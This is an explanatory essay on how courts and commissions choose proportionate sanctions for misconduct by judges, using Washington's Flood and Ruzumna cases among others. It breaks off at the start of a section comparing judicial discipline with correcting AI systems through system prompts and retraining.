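The bargain can be unfair to judges too. An innocent judge may resign because fighting the charges would take years, and outsiders cannot tell because the negotiation is private. Court review offers some protection. Missouri's supreme court, for example, checks the evidence even when a judge admits the charges. But Thornhill gave up his hearing in return for a recommendation, and the court rejected it and removed him based on his own admissions. Judges who know this may be less willing to settle. Giving judges the right to withdraw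 their admissions if the court rejects the agreed sanction would reduce that risk. The court noted that Thornhill had not asked to withdraw his.

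## How commissions and courts choose a sanction

Missouri's commission and supreme court had the same admitted facts about Judge Thornhill, but the commission proposed a suspension and a delayed resignation, and the court removed him. A code of judicial conduct cannot settle such a disagreement, because it sets standards of behaviour without attaching sanctions to them. Wolf (2006), who was an appeals judge and a member of Florida's commission, points out in *Judicial Discipline in Florida* that breaches of the same rule can range from minor to very serious.

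Courts and commissions try to make each sanction proportionate, meaning that it fits the misconduct, is consistent with the sanctions other judges have received, and serves the purpose of discipline.

### Conduct, past cases and purpose

To compare a sanction with the misconduct, a commission or court asks how serious the breach was. New Jersey's supreme court grades drink-driving by judges this way. Gray found that the court imposed at least a public reprimand, and censure or suspension for a second conviction, for additional offences, or when a judge tried to use the office to escape the charge.

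Past cases help a court treat judges in similar cases alike. Michigan's supreme court expects its commission to show that it treats "equivalent cases in an equivalent manner". In 1994 Mississippi's court halved a recommended sanction after comparing it with an earlier case. The commission had recommended a 30-day unpaid suspension and a $2,000 fine for Judge Peyton, who had dismissed a case after private communications with the defendant. The court had previously approved a 30-day suspension and a $500 fine for Judge Mullen, who had altered court records and secretly bought property that a debtor was entitled to redeem. It gave Peyton a 15-day suspension and a $1,000 fine.

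California's supreme court is more sceptical of such comparisons. When Judge Broadman argued in 1998 that other censured judges had done worse, the court replied that comparing sanctions was "neither required nor determinative", because the facts often vary too much. Past sanctions can also mislead because a judge who agrees to a sanction may receive a lighter one than a contested case would have produced, and because later offenders have had more warning. Wisconsin's court suspended Judge Dreyfus for 15 days in 1994. In 2000 it suspended Judge Waddick for six months for similar conduct, partly because he could have read the Dreyfus decision. Waddick's record was also much worse, with false certificates every month for seven years compared with six in total for Dreyfus, so the warning probably explains only part of the difference.

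Courts that compare a sanction with its purpose consider its future effects. The Washington Supreme Court wrote in *In Re Disciplinary Proceeding Against Deming* (1987) that a sanction must restore the dignity of the office, protect the public and prevent a recurrence. Wisconsin's court reasoned similarly about Stern, a municipal judge who had also held a seat on a school board. The commission wanted a 15-day suspension, but the court chose a public reprimand, partly because Stern had given up the board seat and was unlikely to repeat the breach.

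The three comparisons can support different sanctions, especially for a judge who keeps committing minor misconduct. In Judge Eiler's case, the new rudeness alone would have justified another reprimand, but the earlier reprimand had not worked.

### Whether a short list of sanctions can be proportionate

A court can only choose from the sanctions that the law provides, a limit that the European Court of Human Rights addressed in *Oleksandr Volkov v. Ukraine* in 2013. Ukraine's Parliament dismissed Volkov, a Supreme Court judge, in June 2010 for "breach of oath". Investigators had concluded that he had reviewed decisions made by his wife's brother and committed gross procedural violations, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. He denied wrongdoing and called the case rigged, according to the Council of Europe's *Oleksandr Volkov v. Ukraine* (2013).

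Ukrainian law then allowed three sanctions for judges: a reprimand, a downgrading of the judge's professional class, and dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights found that these "left little room for disciplining a judge on a proportionate basis". If misconduct deserved more than a downgrade but less than dismissal, any sanction the disciplinary body picked would be too light or too heavy, however carefully it weighed the facts.

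The judgment gives this argument only modest legal support. The European Court of Human Rights held that the dismissal violated Volkov's right to respect for his private life, which includes professional relationships. But it had already found the parliamentary vote unlawful under Ukrainian law, and it said that this alone would have been enough for a violation. It also criticized the absence of time limits for bringing a case, a settled meaning for "breach of oath" and independent review. Ten years later, when judges of Ukraine's Constitutional Court complained about their own dismissals, the court found that the legislation had not changed in a way that made it more foreseeable, according to the summary of *Ovcharenko and Kolos v. Ukraine* (2023).

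Florida's list was even shorter until 1996, when voters added fines and suspension to reprimand and removal. Wolf leaves most of the earlier cases out of his comparison because nobody can know what the commission would have recommended with more options. A gap in the list therefore affects later cases too, because it makes earlier sanctions poor guides.

The number of sanctions matters less than the gaps in severity between them. New York has three public sanctions and none between censure and removal, but its commission can also send private letters of caution, and an independent court can review the outcome.

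Some judges doubt that severe sanctions short of removal are appropriate. Justice Lewis of Florida's supreme court argued that a judge whose misconduct is bad enough for an enormous fine should be removed from office. Missouri's court took a similar view of Thornhill's fitness to serve. Their objection is strongest against very heavy fines and long suspensions, and it is not a reason to do without several milder sanctions.

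### Checklists in Washington and Michigan

Many courts use a list of factors to choose a sanction. The best-known list comes from the case of Mark Deming, a Washington district judge. He had made sexual remarks to women who worked in or around his court and had touched some of them. He had also let a probation employee with whom he was having a relationship make recommendations in his courtroom.

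Deming argued for a reprimand or censure because he had cooperated and had admitted that the relationship was inappropriate. The Washington Supreme Court set out ten factors and found that most counted against him. His behaviour formed a pattern, often took place in public, and exploited his position. He blamed a plot by his accusers, and nothing suggested that more time on the bench would change him. He had already left office, so the court disqualified him from holding it again and said it would have removed him if he were still a judge.

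In 1999 the Washington Commission on Judicial Conduct adopted an expanded version as Rule 6(c) of its *Rules of Procedure*. Michigan's supreme court announced seven factors of its own in *Brown*, which Gray dates to 2001. The table compares the three lists, with a dash where a list lacks a factor.

| Factor | Deming | Rule 6(c) | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated act or pattern | Yes | Yes | A pattern is worse |
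| Nature, extent and frequency | Yes | Yes | – |
| In or out of the courtroom | Yes | Yes | Misconduct on the bench is usually worse |
| Official capacity or private life | Yes | Yes | – |
| Effect on the judiciary's integrity and public respect for it | Yes | Yes | Harm to the actual administration of justice is worse than harm to appearances, and conduct affecting neither is less serious (two factors) |
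| Use of the position to satisfy personal desires | Yes | Yes | – |
| Whether the judge acknowledges the acts | Yes | Yes | – |
| Effort to change | Yes | Yes | – |
| Length of service | Yes | Yes | – |
| Earlier record | Complaints | Discipline | – |
| Intent | – | Flagrant and intentional violation of the oath | Premeditated misconduct is worse than spontaneous |
| Injury to other people | – | Yes | – |
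| Cooperation with the commission | – | Yes | – |
| Following an official ethics opinion | – | Evidence of good faith | – |
| Effect on finding the truth | – | – | Preventing a just result is worse than delaying it |
| Unequal treatment by race, sex or religion, for example | – | – | Worse than breaches without it |

Rule 6(c) improves on Deming's factor about earlier complaints by using earlier discipline, which shows that a commission found misconduct. Commissions dismiss most complaints, so a long list of them may show only that the judge handles bitter cases.

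Each of Michigan's factors states which kind of misconduct is worse, whereas Washington's "length of service" factor could count for or against a judge. Michigan's factors also concern only the misconduct, not the judge's history or attitude. The Michigan court does consider attitude, however. When it suspended Judge Hathaway for six months in 2001, it called her failure to acknowledge her misconduct "highly relevant".

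Courts use even the word "pattern" in different ways. Gray found that it can mean several acts of the same kind, unrelated acts that together show disregard for a judge's duties, or a series of acts in one scheme. The ambiguity matters because removal often depends on a pattern. Of the 110 removals in her study, only one rested on just two non-criminal acts.

Louisiana, Utah, Illinois and other states have borrowed or adapted the Deming list. Washington's court was still using the list in April 2026, when it upheld the removal of Judge David Ruzumna, according to a case summary by Notice Registry (2026).

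### Alaska's baseline method

Alaska's supreme court censured Judge Dooley using a method that starts from the sanction the ABA's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions* recommend for the duty broken, the state of mind and the injury, and then adjusts it.

State of mind has three levels. A lawyer acts intentionally when aiming at a particular result, and knowingly when aware of the nature or circumstances of the conduct but without that aim. A negligent lawyer fails to notice a substantial risk that a reasonable lawyer would have noticed. The Standards then recommend a sanction for each combination. These are the recommendations for mishandling a client's property:

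| State of mind | Actual or potential injury to the client | Recommended sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly converted the property | Some | Disbarment |
| Knew or should have known that the handling was improper | Some | Suspension |
| Negligent | Some | Reprimand |
| Negligent | Little or none | Admonition |

Aggravating factors such as a selfish motive, a vulnerable victim or false statements during the investigation can raise the recommended sanction, and mitigating factors such as inexperience, remorse or an attempt to put things right can lower it.

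Alaska's court first applied the method to a judge in 1990. The judge had validated blank airline ticket stock and taken a reduced-fare flight under agreements that had already ended. Gray's account of the decision shows how the court reached its sanction:

1. The judge had broken the duty to avoid an appearance of impropriety. The Standards do not address this duty directly, because lawyers generally do not owe it.
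2. The judge had been negligent in failing to see a substantial risk that issuing the tickets to oneself might look improper.
3. The actual or potential injury was "nearly negligible".
4. The Standards recommend an admonition, which is a private reprimand, for negligence that causes little injury, whatever duty the lawyer broke. The court adopted this as its baseline for similar cases involving judges.
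5. The court found six mitigating factors and no aggravating ones, and privately reprimanded the judge.

The six mitigating factors did not reduce the sanction below the baseline. The Alaska Supreme Court said that no "magic formula" determines how many such factors justify a reduction. The first three findings therefore decided the outcome, and they allow comparison with later cases. In 2000 the court publicly reprimanded Judge Johnstone, who had also negligently created an appearance of impropriety. It found that his conduct had caused actual and significant harm, which seems to explain why his reprimand was public rather than private.

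The method is harder to use when a judge's misconduct has no close equivalent among lawyers. In Judge Dooley's case, Alaska's commission wrote that the Standards were difficult to apply to judges because judges' duties differ from lawyers' in many respects, and it set out the Deming factors for contrast. The court noted that the commission had not separated the baseline from the final sanction, although that separation is the main point of the method.

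### Wilful misconduct and conduct prejudicial to justice

Some states sort misconduct into two classes before choosing a sanction. Many state constitutions list both "willful misconduct in office" and "conduct prejudicial to the administration of justice" as grounds for discipline. California's supreme court distinguishes them by whether the judge was acting in a judicial capacity and whether the judge acted in bad faith.

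| | Acting as a judge | Not acting as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | Wilful misconduct | Prejudicial conduct |
| Good faith | Prejudicial conduct, if it would damage public esteem for the office in the eyes of an objective observer | Neither |

Wilful misconduct requires that a judge do something he or she knew or should have known was beyond a judge's power, for a purpose other than faithfully carrying out judicial duties. A judge who jails a lawyer to settle a grudge commits wilful misconduct, while one who sincerely but mistakenly believes the law allows the jailing may commit prejudicial conduct. A judge who lies on a private insurance form would also commit prejudicial conduct, because he or she acted in bad faith but not as a judge.

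Wilful misconduct is more serious than other misconduct, but a judge can lose office for either. California's Supreme Court reasoned in 1995 that a judge who cannot recognize outside activities that damage the judiciary may be unfit, even if the judge does good work in court. The meaning of "wilful" also varies by state. Wisconsin's Supreme Court called Judge Ziegler's violation "willful" while accepting that it was inadvertent.

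### Length of service and reputation

Length of service can help or harm a judge. Louisiana's court imposed no sanction on Judge Marullo for a technical violation in 1997, partly because he had never faced official discipline in 22 years. Mississippi's court removed Judge Hopkins in 1991, saying that 19 years were "more than enough time" to learn how a judge should behave. Alaska's commission treated Dooley's short time on the bench as a mitigating factor.

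These decisions are easier to reconcile if length of service counts as evidence on two separate points. Experience suggests that the judge knew the rule, which makes a breach harder to excuse. A long record without discipline suggests that the judge can follow the rules and is less likely to offend again. The ABA's Standards list the two separately, with substantial experience as aggravating and a clean record as mitigating. The Deming list has a single entry for length of service, so a court that uses it has to explain which point it means.

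Reputation is weaker evidence. Illinois counts a past reputation for integrity in the judge's favour, according to Injustice Watch, a news organization that covers Cook County's courts. But Gray found that courts do not let a good reputation prevent a suspension or removal that the misconduct justifies. Letters of support usually come from people the judge treated well. Sixteen lawyers described Judge Elliston as abusive, and Missouri's court reasoned that his good conduct towards others showed only that he did not mistreat everyone.

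In 1998, Judge Duckman of New York asked the court to weigh the 16 criminal cases he had improperly disposed of against his whole career in a busy court. The majority replied that this would at best show erratic behaviour, which is itself a fault in a judge, and removed him. Judge Bellacosa, dissenting, considered the 16 cases exceptional when set against the full docket and would have censured him. Bellacosa's approach is sound for honest mistakes, which any busy judge will make, but less convincing for deliberate disregard of the law, which the majority found.

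### Remorse, cooperation and the right to a defence

Courts treat remorse as a sign that a milder sanction will work. Florida's supreme court wrote that because Judge Graham showed none, it could only presume that he would keep breaking the code after a reprimand. How much remorse counts depends on when and how often a judge apologizes. Arizona's court gave little weight to Judge Jett's remorse in 1994 because she had acknowledged wrongdoing in four earlier matters and then offended again.

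However, a judge who did nothing wrong has nothing to regret, and a judge who disputes the charges cannot easily apologize for them. New Jersey's court tried to address this problem in 1993, when it suspended Judge Seaman for sexually harassing a law clerk. It stated that it was not penalizing him for defending himself, but could not give him credit for contrition. The distinction is fair in principle, but it may make no practical difference to the judge. If an apology would have led to a censure and a denial leads to a suspension, a judge who denies the charges and loses receives a harsher sanction because of the denial.

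Refusing to cooperate can lead to an even harsher sanction. New York's commission has treated a failure to hand over court money as grounds for admonition or censure. In eight cases it removed judges who had also ignored its letters, of which it usually sends at least three, and failed to appear to testify. These judges had offered no defence at all. Lying to investigators and intimidating witnesses are also separate wrongs, and both directly affect whether the public can trust the judge.

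The hard cases involve judges who fight the charges in ways a commission finds tiresome or implausible. In 1996 Indiana's court accepted that the duty to cooperate does not require a judge to admit misconduct or give up a defence, but it still held an "unbelievable" late explanation against Judge McClain. In 1998 Oregon's court found Judge Gallagher's defence "vigorous" but not improper. An explanation that a commission disbelieves may still be true, so a court should want proof of deliberate falsehood before increasing the sanction.

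Some states limit how a judge's lack of cooperation or candour can count against them. In California, the commission may consider a lack of cooperation in choosing a sanction but not in deciding whether the misconduct happened. Wolf cites a Florida ruling under which a lack of candour can be a basis for removal or reprimand only if the commission formally charges and proves it. Florida's approach gives the judge notice and a chance to answer, and other states could apply it to any uncooperative conduct that makes a sanction heavier.

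Rewarding cooperation also fails if courts ignore the agreed sanction. Hathaway had agreed to a 30-day suspension, but the Michigan Supreme Court imposed six months. Two dissenting justices warned that judges would be wise to "consent to nothing" if the court could always increase the sanction.

### Why blame matters if discipline is not punishment

Rule 6(d) requires the Washington Commission on Judicial Conduct to fit the sanction to the judge's "level of culpability". This seems to conflict with the courts' insistence that discipline is not meant to punish judges, because punishment depends on blame, while protecting the public depends on what the judge is likely to do next.

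A judge's degree of fault can still be good evidence of future risk. A judge who broke a rule through carelessness may need only a clear warning, while one who knowingly broke it for personal gain has shown that knowing the rule is not enough to prevent misconduct. Fault also affects public confidence, since litigants have more reason to fear a judge who deliberately favours friends than one who overlooked a conflict of interest.

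This explanation works less well for illness and addiction. The ABA's Standards treat personal problems and impairments as mitigating, which makes sense if the question is what the judge deserves. But a judge with an untreated drinking problem may be more likely to offend again than one who drank too much once. If the aim is protection, the same problem could justify a heavier restriction. New Jersey's court addressed both concerns in the 1991 case of Judge Connor, who had driven drunk and left the scene of an accident. It gave weight to his remorse and rehabilitation and limited the sanction to a public censure, but barred him from drink-driving cases until his recovery was secure.

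Fines are harder to explain as protection. Wolf thinks it "not totally clear" whether Florida's 1996 amendment introduced an element of punishment or only a stronger deterrent. The state's supreme court has since repeated that the primary purpose of discipline is to assess a judge's fitness. Paying a fine does not make a judge fitter, so its justification must be deterrence or punishment. If a court imposes a fine for a breach that neither the judge nor anyone else is likely to repeat, punishment seems to be the only purpose left.

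### Whether an unweighted list permits any result

A list such as Deming's sets out what a court should consider but not how much each factor matters, so critics can fairly ask whether a court could reach any result it liked and then cite the factors that support it. Eiler's case is good evidence for this concern. Nine justices considered the same 14 factors and split among a reprimand, a five-day suspension and a 90-day suspension. In *In re Disciplinary Proceeding Against Eiler*, Sanders said the lead opinion relied too heavily on Eiler's earlier reprimand, but Rule 6(c) doesn't specify how much weight a court should give it. He also accepted that the factors "largely militate against Judge Eiler" and still chose the lightest of the three sanctions.

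This freedom has limits. None of the nine justices voted to remove Eiler, and the factors in Deming's case left little room for a mild sanction. A list of factors seems to rule out the extremes in most cases, but it doesn't settle which of two neighbouring sanctions to impose. That choice can still matter a great deal to the judge being disciplined, particularly where no sanction lies between censure and removal.

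Unexplained choices also invite suspicion of bias. When Mississippi's court removed Judge Chinn in 1992 for ticket-fixing and other misconduct, a dissenting justice argued that Chinn, who was Black, had received a penalty "grossly disproportionate" to those in similar cases. A court that relies on a list of unweighted factors cannot easily disprove such an accusation.

Gray accepts that no formula can balance the factors, and she thinks a mechanical method would probably be unwise. She recommends that commissions and courts explain which factors decided each case, compare it with similar ones and publish the decision. They should also agree on their standards outside any particular case, including what counts as a pattern and how much weight a judge's record deserves. Written reasons would not have made the judges in Eiler agree, but they let later courts see how a sanction was chosen and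 challenge weak comparisons.

She also suggests baselines for common problems. A first finding of substantial delay in one case might lead to an informal response, and a second finding, or delay in several cases, to a public reprimand. Alaska's method shows that a baseline narrows the dispute to a few findings, although a court can still disagree about whether a judge acted negligently or knowingly.

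The main obstacle is that too few cases are public. Gray proposes including private sanctions, with the judges' names removed. In California, that would have made nearly five times as many cases available from 2016 through 2025. A commission could draw up baselines from its own files without publishing them, but then judges and the public could not check whether it followed them.

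## Two recent cases that test proportionality

Washington's supreme court recently applied the Deming factors, the unweighted list it uses to choose sanctions, to two judges whom the state's commission wanted removed. In December 2025 the court unanimously refused to remove Tracy Flood, whose harshness and poor management had contributed to 19 staff departures and to harm to people with cases in her court. In April 2026 it unanimously removed David Ruzumna, a substitute judge who had misused a colleague's signature stamp to seek a $10 parking discount.

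### Judge Flood's court

Voters elected Flood in November 2021 as the only judge of the municipal court in Bremerton. She succeeded a judge who had served for 24 years, and she was the city's first woman judge and first Black judge. Chief Justice Stephens (2025) recounts in *In re Disciplinary Proceeding Against The Honorable Judge Tracy S. Flood* how Flood's relations with staff and lawyers soon became strained. Flood reduced some employees to tears. One had a panic attack after a confrontation with her, and others reported depression and lost sleep. She reacted harshly when an employee asked questions, though the employee had explained that a brain injury might make them necessary. The 19 people who left included some Flood had hired as replacements.

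The court's work also suffered:

- Bail bonds that the court should have released piled up in a drawer, because Flood had added a hearing to the process and there were too few staff to keep up.
- The court collected restitution from offenders but did not send it to victims, and at one point held about $40,000.
- A defendant spent 30 days in jail because the hospital that was supposed to restore his or her competency for trial never received the order.
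- Police wrongly arrested someone on a warrant that the court had cancelled without telling them.

Flood admitted breaking the rules on courtesy and public confidence. The commission also found that she had failed in her duty to work competently and diligently, and the court agreed. It held that a judge breaks this duty by continuing practices that he or she knows, or should know, seriously disrupt the court and could harm people's liberty or property.

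The court and the commission disagreed about how much of the damage to blame on Flood. The court accepted evidence that some staff and lawyers were biased against her. One Black employee said he ate lunch in his office to avoid his colleagues' hostile talk about her. She was also new to the bench and had no fellow judge to consult. Stephens therefore cautioned against treating every consequence of the staff departures as Flood's misconduct.

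### Why the court presumed that Flood could improve

The commission recommended removal mostly because it doubted that Flood would accept coaching. She had not followed all the advice of the court managers who volunteered to help her. The court replied that this advice concerned operations and that no experienced judge had mentored her. LaTricia Kinlow, the volunteer whose testimony the commission mainly relied on, had agreed that a judicial mentor would help.

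The court also relied on what it called a central premise of discipline, "a presumption that judges will heed court orders". It reasoned that without this presumption, admonishments, reprimands, censures and even suspensions would be meaningless. When a judge has not flagrantly and intentionally violated the oath of office or misused power, a court must start by presuming that the mentoring it orders will work.

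This reasoning explains why milder sanctions exist, but it doesn't show that any particular judge will improve. The presumption makes most sense as a default that evidence can overturn, and the best evidence is how the judge responded to earlier discipline. California's supreme court removed Judge Doan in 1995 after two public reprovals and a private admonishment had failed. According to Gray, the court remarked that she had already had "three opportunities for reformation". Flood had never been disciplined, so the commission had only her response to informal advice as evidence.

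The presumption makes it hard to remove a judge for bad temper or poor management the first time a case reaches the court. That protects judges who can learn, but staff and litigants bear the risk that the court is wrong about a judge. Flood did not seek re-election in 2025, so nobody will soon find out whether the court was right about her.

### From removal to 30 days

After ruling out removal, the court compared Flood with two judges it had suspended. It suspended Judge Eiler for five days in 2010 for insulting litigants who had no lawyer. It suspended Judge Tollefson for five months in 2000 under an agreed order. He had used angry language towards court staff and other judges, issued orders without notifying the parties, investigated cases himself, and asked a reporter to write an article about someone appearing before him.

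Flood had never defied a disciplinary order, whereas Eiler had continued her misconduct after an earlier reprimand. Flood's inexperience also favoured her, since she had less than four years' experience and Eiler and Tollefson each had close to 20. The court found that her management failures, unlike some of Tollefson's conduct, did not suggest intentional disregard of duty. But she had mistreated staff so often and so seriously that several resigned. The court concluded that she deserved a longer suspension than Eiler and a shorter one than Tollefson, and that 60 to 90 days could be proportionate.

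The court did not consider its own 1999 decision to suspend Judge Hammermaster for six months. Among other things, he had threatened defendants with life imprisonment over unpaid fines and held trials in their absence. Like Flood's case, his combined harshness with a poor grasp of the job, and it might have supported a longer suspension for Flood. But Hammermaster had 30 years' experience, and he threatened defendants he could jail.

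The court then reduced Flood's suspension to 30 days without pay and censured her. Washington's constitution suspends a judge with pay as soon as the commission recommends removal, so Flood had been off the bench since 31 January 2025. The period for registering as a candidate also fell during that paid suspension. The court accepted that a paid suspension is not a sanction, but it gave weight to the suspension's effect on Flood and the message it had sent about the seriousness of her conduct. The 30 days began at once, on 4 December, and ran slightly past the end of her term on 31 December. She must complete a mentoring or coaching programme approved by the chief justice before she can hold judicial office again.

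Justice Johnson dissented from the suspension. He agreed that removal was unjustified and reasoned that the paid suspension, which followed from a mistaken recommendation, should never have happened. Because Flood had already been off the bench for almost a year, Johnson would have imposed nothing more.

The majority's position is hard to defend by counting days. Ten months is far more than 60 to 90 days if all time away from the bench counts, but she had served nothing if only unpaid time counts. But a suspension without pay also shows the public that the court itself condemned the conduct, which the automatic suspension could not do because it rested on a recommendation that the court rejected.

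### A parking discount and a signature stamp

Ruzumna was a practising lawyer who had worked as a substitute judge in several courts around Seattle since 2013. A garage near the King County courthouse charged $30 a day, or $20 for county employees who showed a badge or other proof. Substitute judges received no badge, and the court's budget director testified that they had not been eligible for the discount since at least 2005.

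An attendant had already refused to accept Ruzumna's name placard and judicial robe as proof of employment. On 16 February 2023, while sitting in place of Judge Rebecca Robertson, he typed a note stating that the King County District Court employed him. He changed the date on Robertson's signature stamp to match, stamped the note without her permission, and added the court seal. The garage manager rejected the note but photographed it. The court's executive committee later removed him from its list of substitute judges.

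Ruzumna told the commission that he had covered the note in random stamps as a joke, to show that only an employee could have got hold of them. The manager testified that the note had no other stamps, and the human resources director, who had taken measurements, testified that there was no room for them. Nobody found the original. The commission concluded that Ruzumna had made up the story and kept repeating it, including under oath. He argued that he deserved only an admonishment.

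The Washington Supreme Court upheld the commission's findings and considered each factor separately.

| Factor | What the court found | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flagrant and intentional violation of the oath | He deliberately misused official insignia for financial benefit | Against him |
| Isolated act or pattern | He used the stamps once but had repeatedly shown judicial items to get the discount | Against him |
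| Nature, extent and frequency | Misusing a judge's signature and the court seal is serious, however small the benefit | Against him |
| In or out of the courtroom | He was not presiding at the time | Little weight |
| Injury to others | He threatened Robertson's credibility and put pressure on the attendant | Against him |
| Official capacity or private life | He was serving as a judge and had access to Robertson's office | Against him |
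| Acknowledgement | He admitted making the note but played it down as a joke | Against him |
| Effort to change | He took an ethics class but did not explain its relevance, and later attacked the commission's lawyer | Against him |
| Length of service | More than ten years as a substitute judge | Against him |
| Earlier complaints | None, and he had a good reputation | In his favour |
| Effect on respect for the judiciary | He put the legitimacy of court documents in question | Against him |
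| Use of the position for personal desires | He used court stamps to try to save money | Against him |
| Cooperation | He was dishonest with the commission | Against him |

The remaining factor in Rule 6(c), on ethics opinions, played no part in the case.

The table makes the case look more one-sided than it was, because the court used the same facts several times. The misuse of the stamp accounts for at least five of the entries against Ruzumna. The court counted his joke defence against him under acknowledgement, and again under cooperation because it found the defence untrue. The finding of a pattern is the weakest, because the attendant never testified, Ruzumna described their earlier exchanges as friendly, and showing a robe to a parking attendant is very different from forging a colleague's approval.

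### Whether the two results are consistent

If sanctions depended on the harm done, the two results would be reversed. Flood's failures contributed to a month in jail for one person and a wrongful arrest for another, while Ruzumna never received the $10.

The court says it removes judges only for flagrant and intentional violations of the oath or misuse of power. Under that test, a judge's intention matters more than the size of the loss. Flood was impatient and managed badly, but the court did not find that she meant to harm anyone or gain anything. Ruzumna, by contrast, tried to deceive someone for his own benefit.

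Before Ruzumna, the court had removed three judges, whose cases Stephens lists in explaining why Flood's was different:

- In 1987 it decided that Deming's sexual harassment, together with his threats to staff, warranted removal.
- In 1994 it removed John Ritchie over misleading travel claims. According to Utter (1994), in *In the Matter of the Disciplinary Proceeding Against John G. Ritchie*, he took trips to Florida and Arizona that were mainly personal and claimed about $2,700 for four of them. He gave one purpose as a "Florida Judicial Conference" that did not exist.
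- In 1999 it removed a judge named Anderson, who had remained president of three companies after joining the bench full-time. He also let a buyer make payments on his car loan while they were negotiating over the price of a business, and did not declare the payments.

Counting Ruzumna, three of the four judges lost office for dishonesty over fairly modest sums. The exception is Deming, who abused his power over women at work. Dishonesty therefore predicts removal by this court better than measured harm does, although deliberate abuse of power can also be enough.

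Dishonesty warrants different treatment partly because it is harder to supervise. A mentor can teach a judge to run a docket or control a temper, and staff will notice if the judge does not improve, but deceit is meant to go unnoticed. Judges also decide whom to believe, and police, jails and hospitals act on their signatures without checking. Robertson testified that she was concerned because of the weight her stamp could carry.

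The two decisions are limited evidence of consistency, since mostly different people made them. At least six of the judges who decided Flood's case were temporary justices, none of whom sat in Ruzumna's. Johnson, who had dissented in Flood's, wrote the opinion in Ruzumna's. He attributed the refusal to remove Flood partly to the principle that a judge's failure to sign a stipulation, or vigorous defence, should not count as an aggravating factor. But Flood had signed a stipulation, and Stephens's main reason was that her misconduct did not reach the threshold for removal.

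### The case that removal was excessive

Ritchie's misleading claims covered five years and Anderson's undeclared payments covered three, but Ruzumna misused the stamp once. Only four of the 110 removals in Gray's study were based on a single criminal act (soliciting prostitution, shoplifting, failing to pay income tax and physically abusing a nursing-home patient). The court in Ruzumna's case made clear that by "fraudulent" it did not mean criminal.

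Johnson answered that Ruzumna's conduct was in one respect worse than Ritchie's and Anderson's, because neither of them had been dishonest while carrying out official duties. This is doubtful for Ritchie, who made his false statements on claims for court business. The 1994 opinion relied on the commission's finding that his misconduct occurred "in both his official and personal capacity".

Judges elsewhere have also kept their posts after worse deceit. Arizona suspended Judge Flournoy for 18 months for misconduct that included tampering with a court transcript. New York's commission censured Judge Bloom for knowingly giving inaccurate testimony in a lawyer's disciplinary case, though he had agreed to the facts.

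The most serious gap in the opinion is that the court rejected an admonishment as too light and then adopted removal without considering whether a long suspension would be enough. It had compared suspensions in detail in Flood's case. The court also did not mention the presumption that judges heed court orders, although Ruzumna had a clean record and had taken an ethics class. The presumption is weaker for intentional misconduct, but the court had not said that it disappears.

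The best answer to these objections is the commission's finding that Ruzumna lied to it under oath. A court that suspends a judge has to trust what he says when he returns. The ABA Journal's *Pro tem judge ousted for creating fake parking document using court seal* describes the note and his claim that it was a joke but omits that finding, so its readers could easily think the sanction absurd.

His status as a substitute may also matter. No voters had chosen him, so removing him did not set aside an election result, as removing Flood would have. A suspension would also have had less effect on someone who sat only when a court called him. The opinion relies on neither point. It treats the misuse of the stamp as dishonesty unfitting for a judge, but does not make clear whether he would have lost office if he had told the truth. Removal bars him from any judicial work in Washington unless the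 court restores his eligibility.

### How often courts and commissions disagree

Gray found 42 cases from 1990 through 2001 in which a reviewing court chose a different sanction from the commission. The courts were almost as likely to choose a harsher sanction as a more lenient one.

| Direction | What the court did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient (22) | Imposed something less than removal | 8 |
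| | Shortened a suspension | 5 |
| | Reprimanded in private instead of in public | 4 |
| | Reprimanded instead of suspending | 2 |
| | Found a violation but imposed no sanction | 2 |
| | Put a suspension on hold | 1 |
| Harsher (20) | Suspended instead of reprimanding or censuring | 7 |
| | Lengthened a suspension | 7 |
| | Removed the judge | 3 |
| | Issued a stronger or more public rebuke | 3 |

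In 1999, Washington's Supreme Court both reduced and increased recommended sanctions. It refused to remove Judge Turco, lengthened Judge Hammermaster's suspension from the recommended 30 days to six months, and removed Judge Anderson when the commission had recommended a four-month suspension.

Judges on the same court also disagreed. Gray counted at least 32 cases with a dissent over the sanction. Dissenters wanted a lighter sanction in 22 cases, including 12 removals, and a heavier one in ten.

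Many disagreements were about how serious the misconduct was, often because one side looked at motive and the other at harm. New York's commission wanted to remove Judge LaBelle, who had jailed defendants without setting bail in at least 24 cases in which he knew the law required him to set it. The court censured him instead, finding that he had acted mainly out of compassion for people whose problems did not belong in the criminal courts. Three dissenters argued that he had knowingly and wrongfully locked people up, whatever his motive. Like Flood, LaBelle kept his post although people had spent time in jail because of his failings.

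Nebraska's commission recommended removing Judge Krepela because, as a prosecutor in 1984, he had altered a copy of a police report in a murder case and asked the officer to change the original or his testimony to match. The state supreme court suspended him for six months instead. Tampering with evidence in a murder case is far more serious than faking a parking note, but the court stressed that Krepela had disclosed the alteration, that 16 years had passed, and that he had done nothing similar since. A dissenting justice would probably have chosen a two-year suspension, but state law allowed nothing between six months and removal, so he voted to remove Krepela.

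Courts were also divided over cases involving illness. Idaho's judicial council recommended removing Judge Becker for alcohol abuse and drink-driving. The court instead suspended him for three months and could remove him at once if he drank again. A dissenter pointed out that Becker had also tried to change a witness's testimony, which the majority did not mention.

Commissions sometimes have practical aims that a court does not share. Arizona's commission agreed to let Judge Carpenter retire on disability, partly to stop paying his salary sooner. He had fallen asleep in court, circulated offensive material and misrepresented facts to the commission. The court understood the wish to save money but removed him.

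In its two decisions, Washington's court placed different amounts of trust in a commission that had seen and heard the witnesses. It accepted the commission's view of Ruzumna's honesty, which the manager's testimony and the measurements supported. In Flood's case it said that it generally deferred on demeanour but saw the facts differently. The contrast is defensible because evidence can settle the past question of whether a page had room for more stamps. Whether Flood would accept coaching was a prediction, and the commission's only special advantage in making it was having watched her testify.

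## Correcting and retraining AI systems

A court can order a judge to work with a mentor, but the judge has to change their own behavior, whereas a company can directly alter its misbehaving AI system, sometimes within hours and while people are still using it.

An AI norm violation is conduct by an AI system that breaks a published rule for its behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out rules for ChatGPT, discourages sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to handle politics. For example, Claude should not volunteer political opinions, and should give the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

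A company can correct two parts of a chatbot. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that result from training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. The company can rewrite the system prompt, go back to an earlier set of weights, or train the weights further.

| Measure | What it changes | Speed | How it can fail |
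|---|---|---|---|
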